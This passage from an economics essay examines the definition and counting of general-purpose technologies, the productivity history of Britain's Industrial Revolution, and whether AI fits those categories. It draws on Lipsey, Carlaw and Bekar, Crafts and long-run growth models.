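The list is also much more detailed for recent centuries, with 14 of its 24 entries dating from the late eighteenth century or later. Inventors may have become more productive, but some entries are also broader than others. "Domestication of plants" covers wheat, rice and maize, which farmers domesticated independently in different regions. The motor vehicle and the airplane have separate entries, although early models of both used the internal combustion engine, which has its own entry too. Dividing ancient farming as finely as modern transport would make the list longer and reduce the share of recent entries.

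### Six characteristics and two definitions

The same three economists explained their rules more fully in the later review that earlier sections have drawn on. Because Bekar and colleagues count technologies as knowledge, workers' skills, company structures and the arrangement of a factory floor can embody a technology just as machines do. This is why the factory system can be on the list next to bronze. To qualify as general-purpose, a technology needs six characteristics:

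1. It develops together with a cluster of technologies that define and support it. Engineers use computers to design chips, for example, and the chips go into better computers.
2. It makes possible many later inventions that are not part of it, as electricity did for the computer.
3. Some of these later inventions change society, politics or the structure of the economy.
4. It has no close substitutes.
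5. It has applications across much or all of the economy.
6. It starts out crude and becomes more complex.

Each technology includes the inventions in its cluster but not the later inventions it made possible. Generators and transmission lines are part of electricity, while the washing machine only depends on it. The railway depended on the steam engine in the same way, so listing them separately follows the rule. But the rule doesn't settle every case, as the dispute over whether the steam turbine is part of electricity showed.

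The sixth characteristic means that a technology becomes general-purpose gradually. Bekar and colleagues say that the electronic computer clearly did not qualify in 1950 and clearly did in 1990, and that the date in between is debatable. A promising technology may also never qualify. Hydrogen fuel cells have many of the right features, but engineers have not made them efficient enough for most of the economy to adopt.

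Bekar and colleagues offer two short definitions of a general-purpose technology. In the narrow version, it "has many uses" across most of the economy. In the broad version, it "is widely used" across most of the economy, so a technology with one use can qualify if enough industries need it. They prefer the broad version, which admits printing, the three-masted sailing ship, the railway, the motor vehicle and the airplane. The narrow version would exclude these five, and presumably the iron steamship, leaving 18 entries.

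They illustrate the test with the three-masted ship. Its cluster included sails, rigging and hulls. Shipbuilders combined three known kinds of sail, and replaced overlapping hull planks with planks laid edge to edge and sealed. The ship made large-scale ocean trade affordable, and merchants developed joint-stock companies and marine insurance because long voyages put a lot of capital at risk. They count European colonialism as the social and political transformation. The ship had no substitute for ocean transport until the iron steamship arrived.

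It also affected science. Navigators crossing the Atlantic found that their compasses drifted from true north, which drew attention to magnetism. In 1600 William Gilbert proposed that the Earth was itself a magnet, which Lipsey and colleagues treat as a step in the long development that led to the dynamo.

The example also shows how loose the distinction between the two definitions is. Bekar and colleagues use the ship to illustrate the broad definition, then observe that it had more than one use, since people used it to carry freight, fight wars, send messages and explore coasts. Counting all of these as "transport" gives the ship one use, while counting them separately gives it at least four.

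### Technologies and principles

Calculus helped people develop a wide range of useful things, but it isn't on the list because Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar classify it as a general-purpose principle. A technology is knowledge of how to carry out a particular activity that creates value, while a principle is an idea that people use to develop many technologies. For example, knowing how to make a lever is a technology that relies on the principle of mechanical advantage, the Greek idea that a small force acting over a long distance can move a heavy load over a short one.

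Biotechnology shows how a scientific principle leads to a general-purpose technology. Understanding the genetic code gave scientists the principle but did not by itself let anyone manufacture anything. Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar date the technology from the later inventions that let scientists cut, sort and join DNA.

Mechanisation is a harder case. In a review of the 2005 book for the website EH.Net, the economic historian Joel Mokyr (2006) reports that the book classes mechanisation as a principle, and remarks that reasonable people could differ about this. The classification does fit the book's rules, because "use a machine in place of a hand" applies to spinning, threshing and sewing but does not specify how to build a spinning machine.

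*Transitions and revolutions* (2018), a chapter in *A History of the Global Economy*, uses "general-purpose technologies" differently, to mean what helps people satisfy human needs. It uses "general-purpose principles" for the things that identify those needs.

### Machine intelligence under these rules

The test that follows applies the rules of Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar to machine intelligence, and its conclusions are not theirs.

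In its widest sense, machine intelligence means machines doing work that used to require human thought. This is mechanisation applied to mental work, so if mechanisation is a principle, machine intelligence looks like one too. People have drawn on the idea to build chess programs, speech recognisers and robot controllers, but it doesn't by itself tell an engineer how to make any of them.

A particular way of achieving transformative AI can still be a technology. Knowing how to train a large neural network (a program that adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers until its output matches examples) is knowledge of how to make something, as biotechnology is. The cluster for this technology would include the chips, data and training methods.

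Full automation, in which machines would draft contracts, mend pipes and care for the sick, is hard to classify. If the systems doing this all came from one training method and progress in one improved the others, they would support each other as generators and transmission lines do, and together they could count as a single technology. If pipe-mending robots depended mostly on advances in motors, batteries and touch sensors that did nothing for contract drafting, there would be several technologies sharing one principle.

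The list and a review by the same authors suggest that transformative AI would count as several general-purpose technologies. The list has separate entries for the Internet and the computers it runs on. The review names robotisation as an emerging general-purpose technology, although computers and electricity make it possible.

Bekar and colleagues' treatment of biotechnology suggests the opposite. They insist that the technology is the "whole bundle of how to do the job", so all the methods of altering genes count as one technology. The size of the bundle then depends on how the job is defined. It is fairly small if the job is "altering genes", but it includes almost everything if the job is "thinking" or "doing whatever people do at work". Bekar and colleagues rejected definitions by function partly to escape such arguments, but these are hard to avoid with machine intelligence.

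The fact that the systems could together replace all human labour wouldn't make them one technology, because a principle can have equally wide effects.

### Why growth is left out of the definition

Bekar and colleagues leave economic growth out of their six characteristics so that researchers can investigate a technology's effect on growth. They give the laser as an example of a technology that qualifies without having disrupted the economy, but it is not among the 24. Neither is robotisation, so their list is incomplete by their own later judgement.

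They add that most growth models of the 1980s defined technology so that any advance had to raise output and productivity at once. Economists therefore could not use those models to study the productivity paradox.

Two of the authors built a model without that restriction. Carlaw and Lipsey, in *A General Theory of Sustained Growth with CoExisting GPTs*, group general-purpose technologies into classes such as materials, power sources, transport equipment, information technology and forms of organisation. Technologies in one class compete, as electricity did with steam, while those in different classes often help each other. Researchers who develop practical applications use one technology from each class. The simulation has three classes, and leaving aside how well the technologies work together, it combines their productivities like this:

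combined productivity = (*G*₁ × *G*₂ × *G*₃)^(1/3)

If a new power source doubles *G*₁ and the rest stays the same, the combined figure rises by a factor of 2^(1/3), or about 26 per cent. A large advance in one class therefore has a much smaller effect on research that depends on all three.

The gain also arrives slowly. A new technology takes over from its predecessor along an S-shaped curve, and the share of its advantage that users have realised after *t* years is:

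share = *e*^(0.07*t* − 7) ÷ (1 + *e*^(0.07*t* − 7))

This gives 1 per cent after 35 years, 50 per cent after 100 and 89 per cent after 130. Carlaw and Lipsey assume that a new general-purpose technology arrives every 35 years on average, so three or four are usually spreading at once, with overlapping effects. Output in the simulation grows by 1.9 per cent a year over the long run, with large fluctuations, and no single technology's arrival determines the pattern.

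Carlaw and Lipsey chose the 35 years and the speed of the curve to make the simulation resemble known facts about growth. The result therefore shows that a technology can matter a great deal without a visible surge, but not that real technologies spread this way. In a later version of the model, growth slows and eventually stops if no new general-purpose technologies arrive, because improvements to the old ones run into diminishing returns.

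The 26 per cent figure applies only if the new technology belongs to one class. If a single advance doubled productivity in all three, combined productivity would also double. Machine intelligence might do something like this if it helped people find better materials, design better engines and organise work better, which would weaken the model's reason for expecting no surge.

Jovanovic and Rousseau required a lasting effect on the whole economy because they were comparing growth in the electrical and information technology eras. A technology with no visible effect would have given them nothing to compare.

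### Field, Mokyr and the boundaries of the class

Alexander Field doubted in 2011 that general-purpose technologies form a useful class. He observed that having many purposes is different from having large effects. The cotton gin, which separates cotton fibre from seed, had one purpose but arguably large effects on productivity. The felt-tipped pen has many uses but adds very little to what older pens could do.

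Bekar and colleagues accept the point about the cotton gin, since nothing in their theory stops other inventions from having equally large effects. Prytkova and Vannuccini (2021) make the same point more generally, treating general-purpose technologies as a subset of influential technologies. This is a reasonable defence of the definition, but it means that readers are wrong to treat a list of general-purpose technologies as a list of the technologies that did most for growth, as they often do.

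Bekar and colleagues exclude the pen because it has close substitutes. Cave and colleagues reject that rule, arguing that almost any general-purpose technology has substitutes, if imperfect ones. For example, gas companies competed intensely with electricity companies for household customers in the 1930s. Bekar and colleagues could correctly answer that nothing replaces electricity in a computer. But a strict reading of "no close substitutes" might still remove the railway from the list, because Fogel estimated that canals and wagons could have carried its freight at an extra cost of less than 5 per cent of national product.

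The rule isn't needed to exclude the felt-tipped pen. Cave and colleagues prefer five criteria, and the pen does poorly on two of them: scope for improvement and the ability to prompt innovation in the industries that use the technology.

Mokyr's objections concern particular entries. He notes that the reader has to decide how many other techniques a general-purpose technology must work with. The list includes ships but not the screw, which almost every mechanical device needs. He also asks why the ball bearing, the pulley and the lever are missing. He thinks the list mixes two kinds of thing. Electric power and microprocessors are inputs used to make many other goods, while ships and printing presses each produce one final output, transport or printed matter, which people then use for many purposes.

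Bekar and colleagues answer some of these criticisms in the later review. They say that screws, like felt-tipped pens, are not general-purpose technologies because they have close enough substitutes in each of their uses. The broad definition covers ships and printing, and readers who share Mokyr's view can use the narrow one instead. This resolves the matter by giving each side its own definition, which is fair enough as long as writers say which one they are using.

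Mokyr's doubt about whether "factory production" is a technique at all is harder to answer. It qualifies in principle, since Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar count forms of organisation as embodied knowledge, but then other forms could qualify too. The joint-stock company is used in nearly every industry, has changed a great deal since the sixteenth century and has made possible many enterprises that no single investor could have paid for. In the review it appears only as something the sailing ship helped to bring about. The choice of which forms of organisation to include seems to rest more on the judgement of experienced historians than on the six tests.

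Mokyr considers such squabbles inevitable and the categories often helpful. He especially likes the book's distinction between two kinds of radical invention. The printing press was radical in its use, because it recombined known techniques, some of them from minting coins, to do something very different. X-rays and smallpox vaccination were radical as technologies, because they had no obvious ancestors.

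Field's broadest doubt was whether steam, electricity and computing, the three cases on which most of the theory is based, have histories that "share enough similarities" to justify a common category. Bekar and colleagues reply that all three have the six characteristics, and that every theory ignores some differences. Economists, for example, find it useful to group firms into monopolies and oligopolies although no two firms are alike. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, note that the literature has focused on what these technologies have in common because it sought general lessons, although each technology provides something distinct.

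The reply works as a defence of the category in theory. But economists group firms by market structure because doing so helps them understand prices. Classifying a technology as general-purpose helps them much less in predicting productivity growth, since Bekar and colleagues themselves say that a surge may or may not follow.

### Two or three, or two dozen

Cantner and Vannuccini (2012), in *A New View of General Purpose Technologies*, describe a "knife-edge distinction" between writers who recognise two or three general-purpose technologies since the Industrial Revolution and those who recognise many more. Writers with short lists see steam, electricity and, with less confidence, information technology as extreme events. The IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) still uses the short list, pairing steam with the first industrial revolution, electricity with the second and information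 technology with the third, with AI as a likely addition.

Bekar and colleagues give three reasons for the longer list. A short list usually has only one general-purpose technology in each period, so nobody can study how several affect each other. Biotechnology, nanotechnology and robotisation, for instance, are developing together now. A short list also hides competition, such as between steam and water power. Finally, researchers have learned something by applying the concept to the waterwheel and the Internet, so it would be a pity to exclude those technologies in advance.

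These are good reasons for studying more technologies, but they don't show that the added ones had effects like those of steam or electricity. People tend to expect such effects when they hear AI called a general-purpose technology.

Bekar and colleagues also considered two rival categories and found both too wide for their models. Mokyr's "macro-inventions" include spectacles, the bicycle and the hot-air balloon. The "techno-economic paradigm" of Christopher Freeman and Carlota Perez covers a cluster of technologies and the institutions around them. Perez and Murray Leach (2022) use this larger unit in *Technological Revolutions* and count five surges since the start of the industrial era, each with its own raw materials, infrastructure, forms of organisation and general-purpose technologies. They compared how various schools divide the same history and decided that none of the divisions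 could be called correct, because each school was answering a different question. They add that the choice of division affects the lessons people take from history.

### How the count changes a forecast

To estimate the chance that AI will speed up growth, a forecaster might start with how often growth has sped up after past general-purpose technologies. This base rate depends heavily on which technologies the list includes.

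Suppose that there have been two relevant accelerations, the American productivity surge of the 1920s and the revival after 1995, and that the forecaster credits them to electricity and computing. The cases since the late eighteenth century then look like this:

| Rule for counting | Cases | Followed by an acceleration | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting effect on the whole economy required (Jovanovic and Rousseau's two cases) | 2 | 2 | 100% |
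| Short list of steam, electricity and information technology | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| List of 24, only technologies with many uses | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| List of 24, all technologies | 14 | 2 | 14% |

Each row covers the same history. The first figure is high more or less by definition, and the others are lower because the longer lists add technologies without adding accelerations.

The column of accelerations is also open to argument. Ristuccia and Solomou found only modest gains from electricity, which would remove one acceleration. If mass production shares the credit for the 1920s, and the Internet shares it for the late 1990s, the full list has four successes out of 14, or 29 per cent. Bekar and colleagues say that railways, the iron steamship, the laser and biotechnology were not clearly followed by a slowdown and then a surge, so the evidence includes real failures.

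With so few cases, none of these percentages is precise. Even if the cases were independent, two successes in three would be consistent with an underlying rate from about 9 to 99 per cent, and two in 14 with one from about 2 to 43 per cent.

The long list also makes it hard to test whether general-purpose technologies speed up growth, because it leaves no period without a recent one for comparison. Electricity took about forty years to show up in manufacturing productivity, and every year since the middle of the nineteenth century has fallen within forty years of the arrival of something on the list of 24. Any acceleration or slowdown in that time therefore came within forty years of a new general-purpose technology.

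The lists also leave out technologies that looked promising and then stalled, like the fuel cell, so the rate for a technology that people merely expect to become general-purpose must be lower. Nanotechnology is the exception. It was listed in 2005 with no date more precise than the twenty-first century, so its entry was a forecast. Agrawal and colleagues doubt that theory can fill the gap, since economic models give little insight into when the next big idea and its productivity gains will arrive.

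If machine intelligence is a principle, none of the four rates would be the right one. Its closest relative would be mechanisation, which is not on any of these lists. Garfinkel's category of revolutionary technologies does not help much either, because his only parallels are the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions, and both became famous for their enormous effects. The Industrial Revolution is the obvious precedent for mechanisation, but its link to a general-purpose technology is disputed. Mokyr reports that Lipsey and colleagues consider steam a relatively minor factor in that revolution.

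## Whether one technology explains the Industrial Revolution

Since the early 1980s, economic historians have greatly reduced their estimates of how much British growth sped up during the Industrial Revolution. Most of the growth they removed had been credited to trades without a famous invention, so the revisions also changed which technologies seem to have mattered.

### How much British growth sped up

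In 1981 the economic historian Charles Feinstein estimated that British TFP growth jumped from 0.2 per cent a year in 1761–1800 to 1.3 per cent in 1801–30. He relied on older output figures by Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole, who had adjusted for inflation with an unsuitable price index. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley built new output estimates, which removed most of the acceleration. *Exogenous or Endogenous Growth?* (Crafts 1995) put TFP growth at 0.00 per cent a year in 1760–80, 0.30 per cent in 1780–1831 and 0.75 per cent in 1831–73.

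Pol Antràs and Hans-Joachim Voth checked this with a method that needs no output figures for separate industries. If workers, landowners and owners of capital all earn more in real terms for the same inputs, the economy must be producing more from those inputs. TFP growth therefore equals the growth of real wages, rents and profit rates, each weighted by its share of national income. Their results were close to Crafts's. In *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution* (2019), Crafts then redid the accounts with newer output data and hours worked instead of numbers of workers.

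| Estimate | TFP growth, % a year |
|---|---|
| Feinstein | 0.2 (1761–1800), 1.3 (1801–30), 0.8 (1831–60) |
| Crafts, 1995 | 0.00 (1760–80), 0.30 (1780–1831), 0.75 (1831–73) |
| Antràs and Voth | 0.1 (1770–1801), 0.5 (1801–31), 0.6 (1831–60) |
| Crafts, 2019 | 0.05 (1760–80), 0.27 (1780–1800), 0.19 (1800–30), 0.46 (1830–56), 1.34 (1856–73) |

In the 2019 accounts, TFP growth passes 1 per cent a year only after 1856, nearly a century after James Watt patented his engine. That result depends on how inputs are defined. Feinstein and two colleagues counted workers rather than hours, at a time when the working week was getting shorter, and found 0.8 per cent for 1856–73. If better schooling counts as an input, Crafts's 1.34 per cent falls to 1.02. He also warns that estimates of hours are unreliable. Voth's figures show people working much longer hours in 1800 than in 1760, which would mean that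 output per hour fell in those decades.

David Greasley and Les Oxley went further and replaced labour in the accounts with "human capital", labour together with its skills. They estimated TFP growth at 0.1, 0.0 and −0.2 per cent a year in Crafts's three periods, which leaves almost no growth for any invention to explain. Crafts (2002), in *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution*, rejects this because it implies an astonishingly high return to a very small rise in schooling. His objection seems right, but the example shows how much estimated TFP growth can change when an analyst redefines an input.

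The slow growth was also a better result than it looks. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) cites models in which the earlier British economy could keep wages constant only if population grew by less than 0.5 per cent a year. It grew by 1.13 per cent a year between 1770 and 1820. On past experience, this would have reduced real wages by about a quarter, but they rose by almost 12 per cent.

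### Dividing steam's contribution by total growth

In Crafts's steam accounts, engines and railways added an average of 0.29 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth between 1830 and 1870. This figure includes investment in engines and railways, which TFP growth leaves out. Dividing it by TFP growth of 0.75 per cent a year therefore gives the wrong share of the Industrial Revolution for steam, 39 per cent.

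There are two ways to make the division consistent. The first is to leave investment out of steam's contribution, as TFP growth does. That leaves only the productivity growth of the steam and railway industries themselves, which averaged 0.12 points, or about a sixth of TFP growth. The second is to compare the full 0.29 with labour productivity growth of about 1.15 per cent a year, which gives a quarter.

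Crafts's 2019 paper reports that in 1760–1830 steam added 0.003 points a year to labour productivity growth and 0.014 points to TFP growth. These two figures must be the wrong way round, because steam's contribution to labour productivity includes its contribution to TFP.

### The split by industry

An older method starts from industries instead of technologies. In 1981 Deirdre McCloskey calculated productivity growth in the industries with good records, such as cotton and iron, and multiplied each rate by the industry's output as a share of national income. Cotton's productivity grew by 2.6 per cent a year and its output was worth about 7 per cent of national income, so it contributed 2.6 × 0.07 = 0.18 points. McCloskey estimated farming separately and assigned the remaining growth to "all others". Crafts repeated the calculation in 1985 and Harley in the 1990s. The table gives contributions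 to TFP growth in 1780–1860, in percentage points a year.

| Sector | McCloskey | Crafts | Harley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Woollens and worsteds | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Iron | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Canals and railways | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Shipping | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| *All modernised industries* | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| Farming | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| All others (the remainder) | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
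| **Whole economy** | 1.19 | 0.71 | 0.55 |

McCloskey and Crafts agree on every named industry and differ only because Crafts replaced Deane and Cole's total with his own lower one. The whole reduction came out of "all others", whose share of TFP growth dropped from 46 per cent to 10 per cent. The claim that progress was confined to a few industries therefore depends heavily on the estimate of total output. If total growth were 0.2 percentage points higher than Harley estimated, the contribution of "all others" would rise from 0.02 to 0.22, more than cotton's.

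Harley's lower figure for shipping shows another boundary problem. Much of the evidence for rising productivity at sea came from falling freight charges for American cotton. Harley had found that these fell largely because merchants pressed the bales more tightly before loading. Whether that counts as progress in shipping or in the cotton trade depends on where the analyst draws the boundary between them.

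Iron contributed only 0.02 points in all three versions, although it is one of the most famous industries of the period. The industry was too small to add more, and its contribution under this method excludes gains in bridges, machines or rails.

In his 2002 paper, Crafts added investment to Harley's figures. By this measure, the modernised industries contributed 0.46 percentage points of the 0.78 per cent annual growth in labour productivity between 1780 and 1860, with 0.34 from their TFP growth and 0.12 from their investment. Crafts chose this wider group partly because it captures the factory system, which some writers count as a general-purpose technology. If productivity gains in the rest of the economy also count as technological change, the total rises to 0.68 points. The narrowest estimate counts only steam, averaging his figures for it over the same eighty years.

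| What counts as the cause | Points a year, 1780–1860 | Share of labour productivity growth |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engines and railways | about 0.11 | 14% |
| All modernised industries | 0.46 | 59% |
| Modernised industries plus TFP growth elsewhere | 0.68 | 87% |

Crafts notes that labour productivity growth was a little under 0.5 percentage points higher after 1780 than in 1700–80, about the same as the contribution of the modernised industries. He concludes that innovation can still explain the acceleration. The match is suggestive, but these industries would account for the full acceleration only if they had added nothing to growth before 1780, and wool and shipping were already large by then.

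One argument for steam lies outside these accounts. The historian E. A. Wrigley held that an economy dependent on wood, animals and water eventually runs out of land and streams, and that coal removed this limit. Steam would then deserve credit for keeping the other inventions from stalling, even if it added little directly. The argument is weak for the early decades, since without Watt's engine Britain would have lost only about 0.1 per cent of its national income in 1800. It is much stronger for the years after 1850, when British industry used far more power than the country's rivers could have supplied.

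### Whether progress was narrow or widespread

Arnold Harberger compared growth spread evenly across industries to yeast and growth concentrated in a few to mushrooms, and he proposed a way to tell them apart. The analyst ranks industries by productivity growth and, starting with the fastest, adds up their shares of output and their contributions to total productivity growth. If every industry improves at the same rate, a fifth of output accounts for a fifth of the growth. The more the growth is concentrated in a few industries, the larger the share that comes from the top fifth of output.

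McCloskey's output weights allow a rough comparison of British industries' shares of output and of TFP growth. The modernised industries produced about a fifth of total output and supplied 44 per cent of TFP growth in McCloskey's estimates, but 62 per cent in Harley's. "All others" produced about three fifths of output and supplied 46 per cent of TFP growth in McCloskey's estimates, but only 4 per cent in Harley's. In Harley's estimates, then, productivity growth was concentrated in a few industries, like mushrooms, rather than spread evenly across the economy, like yeast. Crafts agrees that the process was not like yeast.

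Peter Temin doubted this. His *Two Views of the British Industrial Revolution* (1996) used evidence from foreign trade, which does not depend on estimates of total output. Suppose British workers become five times better at making cotton cloth and no better at making hats. Their time now earns more in cloth, so Britain should export cloth and import hats. If cotton and iron were the only industries making progress, exports of other manufactures should have dwindled.

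Britain kept exporting manufactures other than cotton, woollens and iron, including linen, cutlery, earthenware, soap and hats. These other goods made up 44 per cent of its manufactured exports in the mid-1790s, 28 per cent in the mid-1830s and 36 per cent in the mid-1850s. *Are We Living in the Middle of an Industrial Revolution?* (1997), a Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City article, uses Temin's result to argue that progress reached a small part of the economy but many industries within it, including those making buttons and pins.

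Harley and Crafts replied in 2000 with a simulation of British trade. In their model, a growing population on a fixed amount of land had to import food, and Britain paid for some of it by exporting other manufactures, even though the industries making them had become little more productive. Temin's evidence therefore doesn't refute the narrow view, but the simulation doesn't show that those industries had no productivity growth.

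Later work has moved both sides a little. Crafts, in *Productivity Growth during the British Industrial Revolution*, accepts new evidence that Britain was already more industrial by the mid-eighteenth century than he had assumed. Because more people already worked in industry, output per industrial worker must have grown faster than he and others estimated in the 1980s, though still more slowly than older writers claimed. Allen (2010) avoids the dispute over 1801–31 by studying 1500 to 1850, and finds that many industries without famous inventions clearly became more productive over that period.

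Under the narrow view, several technologies drove the Industrial Revolution. Cotton grew through spinning machines first designed for water or muscle power, iron through new furnaces and coal fuel, and inland transport through canals and then railways. A single cause is easier to imagine under Temin's view, since something may have helped makers of hats and pins as well as cotton spinners. But steam can hardly have been that cause, because in 1800 it was used mostly in mines, textile mills and metalworks.

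### A new method of invention

Some writers look for that common cause in how people invented. The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead wrote in *Science and the Modern World* (1925) that the greatest invention of the nineteenth century was the invention of the method of invention. He meant the organised work of turning scientific ideas into products by attacking one difficulty after another, and he thought German technical schools had done this best. The economist Zvi Griliches used almost the same phrase in 1957 for a far narrower method, hybrid corn breeding, because breeders could use it to create a new variety for each farming region.

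In his 2021 article on AI, Crafts wrote that the essence of Britain's Industrial Revolution was the "invention of a new method of invention", which sped up technological progress in the long run, rather than rapid short-run productivity growth, which Britain did not have. Some economists, including Cockburn, Henderson and Stern in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* (2018), now see AI as a research tool of this kind.

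A method of inventing can raise growth for longer than an ordinary invention, which raises it only while the invention spreads. An invention that eventually raises national output by 10 per cent and takes fifty years to spread adds about 0.2 percentage points a year to growth over that period. Ten such inventions arriving together add about 2 points a year, but growth still falls back after fifty years. A method that makes inventors twice as productive doubles the rate of new inventions, so growth stays higher unless new ideas become harder to find.

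Growth accounts cannot measure a way of inventing, because it has no equipment that earns income and no industry that supplies it. All of its effects would appear as TFP growth in the industries that use the resulting inventions, or as contributions from other technologies.

Crafts's 1995 paper is closer to the view that the Industrial Revolution was a series of separate inventions. It argues that the great inventions of the period were central to growth and are best treated as shocks from outside the economy, or roughly as luck. The two views can be combined, since luck may have produced the first great inventions while a better method improved them. Distinguishing between the two views would require evidence from several places.

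One test of whether a method was at work is whether growth lasted. British TFP growth reached its nineteenth-century peak in 1856–73, long after the first spinning machines and Watt engines, as one would expect from a method. But railways and the steamship, which came later than Watt's engine, would also have kept growth high in the middle of the century. British TFP growth then fell to 0.68 per cent a year in 1873–1913, or to 0.10 per cent if better schooling and the move to more skilled jobs count as inputs. This slowdown doesn't show that there was no method. A method could have spread to the United States, where TFP growth rose from 0.4 per cent a year in 1855–90 to 1.3 per cent in 1890–1905, and British TFP growth later reached an all-time high of 2.44 per cent a year in 1950–73.

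Another question is whether inventive activity rose across unrelated trades. The number of English patents rose about fivefold between the 1770s and the 1820s. Patents are an imperfect guide, because many inventors did without them and a reform in 1852 made them much cheaper. Still, a rise in technically unrelated trades would be evidence for a common cause. On this point, Temin's evidence supports Crafts's 2021 argument more than Crafts's own narrow estimates do, at least for the period before 1830.

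The most direct evidence of a common method would come from inventors' working practices. If there was one, people in different trades should have used the same techniques, such as systematic trials or scale models, and produced more inventions for the same effort. A rise in the number of inventions alone may only mean that more people were trying, perhaps because the rewards had grown. Nobody has a good measure of inventive effort for the eighteenth century.

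The main explanations of Britain's lead divide along similar lines. Robert Allen argues that high wages and cheap coal made machines that saved labour and burned coal more profitable in Britain than elsewhere. Joel Mokyr emphasises the Enlightenment, which encouraged people to collect and share practical knowledge. Mokyr's account is closer to a change in method, while in Allen's the incentive could have changed without the method changing. *Explaining the First Industrial Revolution*, a review of both, finds each promising but short of evidence, and suggests that they may be complementary. *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* (Crafts, 2021) still calls the reason for faster technological progress controversial.

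### Accelerations without named technologies

Other researchers have fitted curves to world population or output over thousands of years and asked when growth sped up, without crediting any technology.

In the simplest version of the model in economist Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), world output is a sum of parts, each growing at its own constant rate, so the fastest-growing part eventually dominates. His preferred version has three modes, which he calls hunting, farming and industry. Output doubles every 224,000 years in the first, every 909 years in the second and every 6.3 years in the third. The world as a whole has not reached the industrial rate because it is still moving out of farming. Each mode grew between 140 and 250 times as fast as the one before. Another step of that size would bring a doubling time of one to three weeks, although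 Hanson says the evidence for this is weak.

"Industry" in this model is a growth rate. It reflects steam, cotton, electricity, computers and everything else people have done since farming stopped dominating output, so the fit doesn't show how many technologies were involved.

Michael Kremer had reached a different picture in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). He started from two assumptions. Each person has the same small chance of inventing something that everyone can use, so technology improves faster when there are more people. And for most of history, better technology led to more people rather than higher incomes. Together these give:

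growth rate of population = *k* × population

Here *k* is a constant. If a population of 100 million grows by 0.1 per cent a year, a population of a billion should grow by 1 per cent. Kremer found that this fitted estimates from one million BC until about 1960, after which population growth slowed as people became richer and had fewer children. He also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By 1500 the largest region (Europe, Asia and Africa together) had the densest population and the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania. This comparison is useful because it does not need precise figures.

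David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy, used world output since 10,000 BC and allowed for random shocks. Its core is:

growth rate of output = *s* × output^*B*

Growth is steady if *B* is zero and speeds up as the economy gets larger if *B* is above zero. Roodman estimated *B* at a little over one half, so each doubling of output makes growth about one and a half times as fast. The equation then implies that output becomes infinite, with a median date of 2047. Roodman doesn't take this literally, since the equation leaves out limits on natural resources, but he sees it as a sign that growth may be less stable than it looks.

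Hanson treats the Industrial Revolution as a change from one growth mode to another. Kremer and Roodman treat it as the part of a single curve where the acceleration became easy to see, so in their models it needs no special cause. The early data are too weak to show which view is right. Published estimates of world population range from 5 to 20 million for 5000 BC and from 170 to 400 million for AD 1, so average growth between those dates could have been between 0.04 and 0.09 per cent a year.

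The output series is not an independent check either, because Hanson's figures for the farming era come from the economist Bradford DeLong, who built them mostly from Kremer's population estimates and assumptions about income per person. The economic historian Timothy Guinnane criticized such population data in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World for the Past Two Thousand Years* (2023). Ben Garfinkel argued in a 2020 essay that the farming-era figures are too unreliable to show that growth was speeding up throughout that era, and that a distinct break at the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well.

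### General-purpose and revolutionary technologies

Garfinkel's later chapter on AI keeps the idea of a distinct break by separating general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the digital computer, from "revolutionary" ones. AI would become revolutionary if it replaced human labour in most domains. General-purpose technologies transform economies, armies and politics, but slowly and unevenly, because firms and governments face obstacles to using them. His closest precedents for the revolutionary kind are the Industrial Revolution and the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming.

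*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) similarly distinguishes two views of AI. In one, AI is a continuation of steam, electricity and computing. In the other, it is a singularity, a break after which familiar trends and ways of governing may stop working. Garfinkel's division is easier to test because his second category has historical examples.

Speed does not separate Garfinkel's categories very well. He describes general-purpose technologies as gradual, but the Industrial Revolution was gradual too. British output per worker rose by only about 16 per cent between 1770 and 1820, and the Neolithic Revolution took thousands of years. Both were revolutionary because of how much had changed by the end. Even with good statistics, an observer in 1820 would have had trouble telling which kind of change was under way.

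The Industrial and Agricultural Revolutions, the precedents for a "revolutionary technology", were also bundles of technologies. Steam and railways accounted for about a seventh of British labour productivity growth in 1780–1860, and even the whole group of modernised industries accounted for only about three fifths. Farming began separately in several parts of the world, with different crops and animals. No single technology in either revolution meets the description Garfinkel gives for AI, so neither revolution provides a clear example of a revolutionary technology.

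The comparison is still useful. If AI replaced human labour in most domains, the change could well be as large as the Industrial Revolution, and someone planning for it would learn more from that period than from the spread of electric motors. But the size of the change wouldn't show whether its cause was one technology or many. If anything, the precedents make several technologies more likely, since changes on this scale have so far needed many inventions, each solving a different problem.

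The machines of the Industrial Revolution each took over one kind of work, so a spinning machine was no help in making iron. An AI system that could learn any job might do alone what once took many machines, but that is a claim about how AI systems work, and the history of the Industrial Revolution offers no evidence for it. Garfinkel's comparison applies only if AI comes to replace people in most kinds of work, and the two precedents cannot show that it will.

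## Whether today's AI meets the definition of a single general-purpose technology

Researchers can already test whether the AI now in use is a general-purpose technology. Most of them apply Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's three criteria of wide use, continued improvement and complementary inventions, but they differ over what "AI" includes. Some mean machine learning, in which a program gets better at a task by working through examples. Others mean only generative AI, the newer programs that produce text, images or computer code on request and became famous with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. A third group also counts the chips and data that these programs need.

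*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025), one of the fullest recent assessments, covers only generative AI. It finds the case for calling generative AI a general-purpose technology strongest on improvement and weakest on wide use.

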